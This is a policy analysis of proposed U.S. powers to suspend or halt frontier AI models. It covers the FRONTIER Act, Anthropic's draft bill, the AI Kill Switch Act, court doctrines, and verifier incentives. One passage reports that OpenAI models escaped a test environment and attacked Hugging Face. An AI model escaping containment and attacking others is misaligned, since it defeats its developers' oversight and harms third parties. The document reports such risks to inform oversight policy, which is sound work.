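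The department has rarely used this power. It issued an emergency standard on asbestos in 1983, which a court blocked, and did not issue another until the pandemic. In January 2022 the Supreme Court blocked an emergency rule that would have made large employers require vaccination or testing.

Several proposals would create a similar power over AI. The FRONTIER Act would give it to the Secretary of Commerce. Anthropic has sent members of Congress a private draft bill, which the law firm Baker Botts describes in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Under that draft, only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The table compares these two proposals with the workplace law and the stricter state laws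 that would survive under Representative Trahan's November outline.

| | FRONTIER Act order | Anthropic's draft | Stricter state laws | Workplace emergency standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Imminent catastrophic risk | Foreseeable, near-term danger of mass casualties (over 50 people) or losses above $1 billion | Federal rule is weaker than the state's | Grave danger to workers |
| Holder | Secretary of Commerce | Commerce Department, if a judge agrees | State officials | Secretary of Labor |
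| Permitted acts | Suspend or restrict a model | Halt a model | Enforce the state law | Issue a binding standard |
| Time limit | 45 days, then 90 days at a time | Not public | None | Permanent standard due in six months |
| Review | Hearing at Commerce, then a federal court | Judge decides before the halt | Courts | Federal appeals courts |
| End | Order lapses, or the Secretary lifts it | Not public | Congress or the state changes the law | Permanent standard replaces it |

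Anthropic would have to obey its own bill, and it would benefit if the government had to persuade a judge before acting. A judge can issue an order within hours, but Commerce would first need evidence that a non-specialist could follow.

The AI Kill Switch Act would give the Department of Homeland Security the power to order a model stopped. It would also require developers to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their most advanced systems, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). An order to stop a model achieves little if the developer cannot reliably stop it.

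### How a FRONTIER Act order would work

The U.S. House bill lets the Secretary begin with a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this step in an emergency. An order can cover every use of a model or only some, such as use by particular customers. It can also cover the developer's own use of an unreleased model. An order extends to modified copies and to later models trained largely on the original's outputs, unless it provides otherwise.

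The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to decide the case. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. If the developer asks on the tenth day and the Secretary takes the full 30 days, only five days remain to issue a final order.

If the 45 days ran out before the Secretary ruled on a hearing the developer had requested, the Secretary couldn't issue a final order. The bill allows one only after that ruling and while a provisional order is in force. The Secretary couldn't issue a second provisional order on the same facts either, so the developer could release the model again even if the danger was real. The deadline gives Commerce a strong reason to be quick, but it is risky for a new office with few staff.

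A developer generally can't go to court until there is a final order, unless it claims the power itself is unconstitutional. Suing doesn't suspend the order, and the judge can overturn it only if it is unlawful or arbitrary. Violating an order could cost a company $10 million a day, and a person who did so willfully could go to prison for up to 10 years.

The bill would bar any other federal restriction based on an imminent catastrophe, even one ordered by the president, but officials could give a different reason for a restriction. The Commerce Department might defend another restriction like the one on Fable 5 as ordinary export control, and a court would then have to decide what had motivated it.

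### Whether the government could act soon enough

Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes the model of licensed private verifiers, welcomed the bill but wanted the government to have more ways to make companies fix problems before a catastrophe is close. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a July 2026 post from the Canary Institute, makes a similar criticism. It also points out that the Secretary would not have to act on a warning and that the new Under Secretary would have no dedicated budget or power to subpoena documents. In his analysis of the June draft, Bullock adds the practical concern that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally seemed sceptical about AI safety.

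Suppose a licensed verifier finds in an ordinary assessment that a developer's safeguards are too weak and recommends corrections. The developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or plans to do, and the verifier has seven more days to judge whether this is enough. By day 30 the developer must send the Under Secretary a report that includes the verifier's opinion. The Under Secretary can order another assessment to check progress, but if the developer still hasn't fixed the problem, no clause expressly lets the Under Secretary order it to do so.

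One clause might supply that power by requiring the Under Secretary to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license." "Corrective action" could mean corrections by the developer, but the clause is in a list of rules for verifiers, who hold the licences. Bullock saw the same weakness in the June draft and thought courts might not let an agency use its general rulemaking power to fill the gap.

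The bill gives the government some power before an emergency. Large developers must follow the safety frameworks they publish, and the Attorney General can ask a court to make them comply. If a company's framework ruled out releasing a model that could help an amateur make a pathogen, a court could enforce that commitment. Developers write most of their own commitments, which weakens this power, although the Under Secretary can set minimum requirements.

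The emergency power may also be available earlier than critics expect. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Read literally, the definition lets the Secretary act on a risk that exists now even if the harm is not close. If a model helped amateurs make pathogens, the Secretary could act against it months before anyone attempted an attack. A developer would argue that this reading gives the word "imminent" no effect.

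Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents AI companies have recently disclosed caused harm on this scale. That wouldn't rule out an order, because both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft base orders on the risk of harm.

In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, proposed adding language on containing AI systems (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). He made the proposal after OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The July bill requires developers to explain how they protect a model's weights from theft and respond to a loss of control, but it doesn't expressly require them to explain how they contain a model during testing.

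Politico, as cited by Lau and colleagues, reports that Trahan's November revision would expand incident reporting and add disclosures and audits for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. These changes would give officials earlier warning. But neither that account nor Broadband Breakfast's description of the outline mentions a power to order corrections. Without the full text, there is no good evidence that the revision fixes the main gap.

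American banking law shows what an earlier power could look like. After regulators left many failing savings institutions open in the 1980s, Congress passed a law in 1991 that requires stricter measures as a bank's capital falls. The regulator first restricts a weak bank's growth, and normally has to close the bank or take control of it if its capital nearly runs out. An AI law could similarly move from a correction order to a partial restriction and then a suspension. But AI safety has no single number comparable to a bank's capital ratio, so officials would still have to agree on when a model had become more dangerous.

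### Baseline rules until new ones are ready

Baseline rules apply until a legislature or agency replaces them. They can protect people while a decision is delayed, without anyone declaring an emergency. California's SB 53 is already a partial baseline for frontier models, but the July version of the FRONTIER Act might remove it too early.

If the bill became law in June 2027, its limits on state law could take effect immediately, because it sets no later start date for them. Rep. Trahan's office says these limits are aimed at California's SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois. The federal duty to publish a safety framework would not begin until June 2028, so California's framework rules might stop applying a year before their federal replacement began. Licensed verification could start much later, because the largest developers have a year to hire a verifier after the first suitable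 one gets its licence. If that licence came in March 2028, a developer could wait until March 2029.

Congress could avoid this gap by letting each state duty continue until the matching federal duty takes effect. Trahan's November outline, as Broadband Breakfast describes it, would also help by letting stricter state laws stand.

The Canary Institute's *Congress moves at tech pace* warns that if a court struck down the federal transparency duties, the ban on state ones might survive, leaving neither set of duties in force. The post suggests tying the ban to the federal duties in the statute.

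The July bill would also let the Under Secretary raise the computing threshold for frontier models, but not lower it. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power, only Congress could extend the baseline to cover them, so a deadlock in Congress would leave them uncovered.

The bill has a useful backup for enforcement. State attorneys general could sue developers for penalties and court orders if the federal Attorney General had not done so, though they couldn't enforce an emergency order. But they would first have to opt in under regulations that the Under Secretary "may" write. If the Under Secretary wrote none, developers could argue that the states had no way to opt in. Congress could solve this by putting the opt-in procedure in the statute.

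### What American courts would accept

Courts have often rejected attempts to use an old power for a new purpose. Congress let its pandemic ban on evictions expire in July 2020. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention then imposed one under a 1944 law on the spread of disease, which lists measures such as fumigation and pest control. The Supreme Court blocked the ban in August 2021 under the major questions doctrine because it found no clear authorization for so broad a ban. The next year, in *West Virginia v. EPA*, the Court used the doctrine to reject the Environmental Protection Agency's attempt to move electricity generation away from coal.

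In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court held 6 to 3 that a 1977 emergency-powers law did not let the president impose tariffs. The law allows him to "regulate" imports in an emergency but does not mention tariffs. The justices in the majority disagreed about whether they needed the major questions doctrine to reach that result, which suggests that a court can reject an overly broad claim of power even on an ordinary reading of the statute.

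*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) made unclear statutes riskier for agencies. For forty years, judges had generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law, but they now decide for themselves which reading is best. A judge would decide what "imminent" means in the FRONTIER Act and whether "corrective action" refers to developers. Congress can still explicitly let an agency decide some matters, such as how often verifiers must report, and judges then mainly check that the agency stayed within its limits and had good reasons.

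A clear statute is easier to defend than an old power stretched to cover AI. A challenger to an export-control order can argue that Congress never meant export-control law to regulate chatbots. The FRONTIER Act names frontier models and specifies who may suspend them and the steps for doing so, so a developer would have to attack the evidence for a suspension order or the law's constitutionality. Bullock makes a similar case for legislation, partly because the government had to improvise when it restricted Fable 5. An improvised order can still work for a while, since a company may prefer negotiating with the government to suing it.

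Clear drafting can't remove every constitutional objection. If courts treated an order as a prior restraint on speech, the FRONTIER Act's 45-day limit on ordinary court review might be a problem. Anthropic's draft would be safer in this respect because a judge would decide first.

When Congress delegates lawmaking power to an agency, it must also give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. This test is easy to meet, and the Supreme Court has not struck down a law for failing it since 1935. The FRONTIER Act requires safeguards good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. This is probably enough guidance for a court, even though officials would find the benefits and risks hard to compare.

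Private bodies face a stricter limit. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court allowed a private company to help run a federal telecommunications fund because the Federal Communications Commission kept the final say. A licensed AI verifier could similarly investigate and recommend a suspension, but Congress would take a serious legal risk by letting it impose one. The FRONTIER Act avoids that risk by leaving the decision to the Secretary.

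The president's power to dismiss officials limits who can hold a fallback power. In March 2025 President Trump fired the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, although the law allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court upheld the firings 6 to 3 in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026) explains that this left protection from removal only for agencies that exercise no executive power. The Court left Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook in place the same day, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court expands presidential firing power, overturning 90-year-old ruling*, but an AI regulator would have little in common with a central bank.

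An agency that can shut down a model clearly exercises executive power, so the president could remove the members of a bipartisan AI commission even if Congress gave them fixed terms. The president could also replace a Secretary of Commerce who disagreed about whether to use the emergency power under the FRONTIER Act.

Congress can still make the office more durable by establishing it in statute, because a president can replace the people who run a statutory body but needs Congress to abolish it. The Canary Institute post compares two bodies that investigate accidents. The National Transportation Safety Board, which is statutory, has lasted for about sixty years. The Cyber Safety Review Board, set up in 2022 under an executive order, lost all its members in January 2025 while it was investigating a major telecommunications breach.

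### Emergency powers that never end

National emergencies in the United States often last much longer than intended. The emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 was still in force more than 45 years later because his successors kept renewing it. Congress had planned to end emergencies by a vote the president could not veto, but *Chadha* ruled that out. In 2019 Congress voted twice to end the emergency President Trump had declared at the Mexican border. He vetoed both resolutions, and Congress failed to override either veto.

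The FRONTIER Act has better protections than this. Each order applies to a particular company, and each renewal needs a new finding based on current facts. The Secretary must lift an order when the risk has passed and must answer a developer's request to lift it within 14 days. Congress must receive a copy of any order within three days. The public might not learn of a provisional order for weeks, though, because the bill requires the Secretary to publish only final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order.

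The bill also sets no limit on the number of renewals. To keep a model off the market for two years, the Secretary would need a 45-day provisional order followed by eight final orders, counting renewals. A Secretary determined to punish a company could write eight findings, and the courts would defer to reasonable ones. Congress could require a judge to approve any restriction beyond six months. Requiring Congress itself to approve it would be worse, because a dangerous model could return to the market if the House and Senate deadlocked.

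### Whether legislators would stop deciding

A fallback power can give politicians an excuse not to decide. European governments that abstained on genetically modified crops knew that the Commission could decide for them. After Congress's ban on evictions expired, the health agency's ban reduced the pressure on members to agree on a new one. But the agency acted only after Congress had failed to renew its ban, so the agency's power can't have caused the original deadlock.

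The formal models suggest that the level of protection in the fallback matters. On the earlier scale for testing rules, the House wants 6, the pivotal senator wants 5 and the president wants 3. If a temporary fallback rule sets testing at 4, they can't agree on any change, and the rule becomes permanent. That may be reasonable, because all three prefer 4 to having no tests.

If the baseline at 4 were due to expire and leave no tests, the three could agree on anything up to 6 as the date approached. The expiry would give them a reason to bargain again, but the public would lose all protection if the talks failed. A safer compromise would keep the baseline in force and require a vote on a replacement each year. Members would have to take a public position, though they could still reject every proposal.

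### Who pays the verifiers

The FRONTIER Act relies heavily on private verifiers, which developers would choose and pay. Bullock warns that under Illinois's audit law, such an arrangement could lead auditors to compete over who causes clients the least trouble. The problem could be severe in AI, where the Canary Institute estimates that only about five companies would need a licensed verifier. A verifier that lost one client would lose about a fifth of its possible market.

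The best test of this worry comes from pollution audits. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Plants normally hired and paid their own auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. Pollution is also much easier to measure again than the risk that a model will escape control.

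The FRONTIER Act has some comparable safeguards. Verifiers must show that they are independent of the AI industry. They send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't withhold an unfavorable one. The Under Secretary can order another assessment to check a verifier's findings.

The rules on losing a licence give verifiers a reason to be honest. A verifier must lose its licence if models it approved turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it identified the problem and recommended adequate corrections that the developer ignored. But inadequate safeguards may not become obvious until after a serious accident.

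Fathom says the verifiers would be "accountable for real-world outcomes," but the bill protects them from most lawsuits. A victim could sue only for death or serious physical injury caused by willful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. Immunity may encourage more firms to become verifiers, since one catastrophe could otherwise bankrupt them. But it leaves losing their government licence as the main penalty for careless work, and the government can't easily threaten to revoke a licence if no other firm can take over.

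Patrick Hedger of the tech trade group NetChoice said the audits in the June draft could put trade secrets at risk, according to the Washington Examiner. The July bill lets developers impose reasonable security rules on verifiers and exempts assessment reports from public records requests.

Congress could go further by having the Under Secretary assign verifiers and pay them from fees collected from developers. Developers could then no longer choose a lenient firm. The current bill says that the developer "shall retain" the verifier, so an Under Secretary who tried to introduce assignment by regulation could lose in court. Assignment would also give the government more influence over verifiers, and a president who wanted lenient assessments could replace an Under Secretary who assigned strict verifiers.
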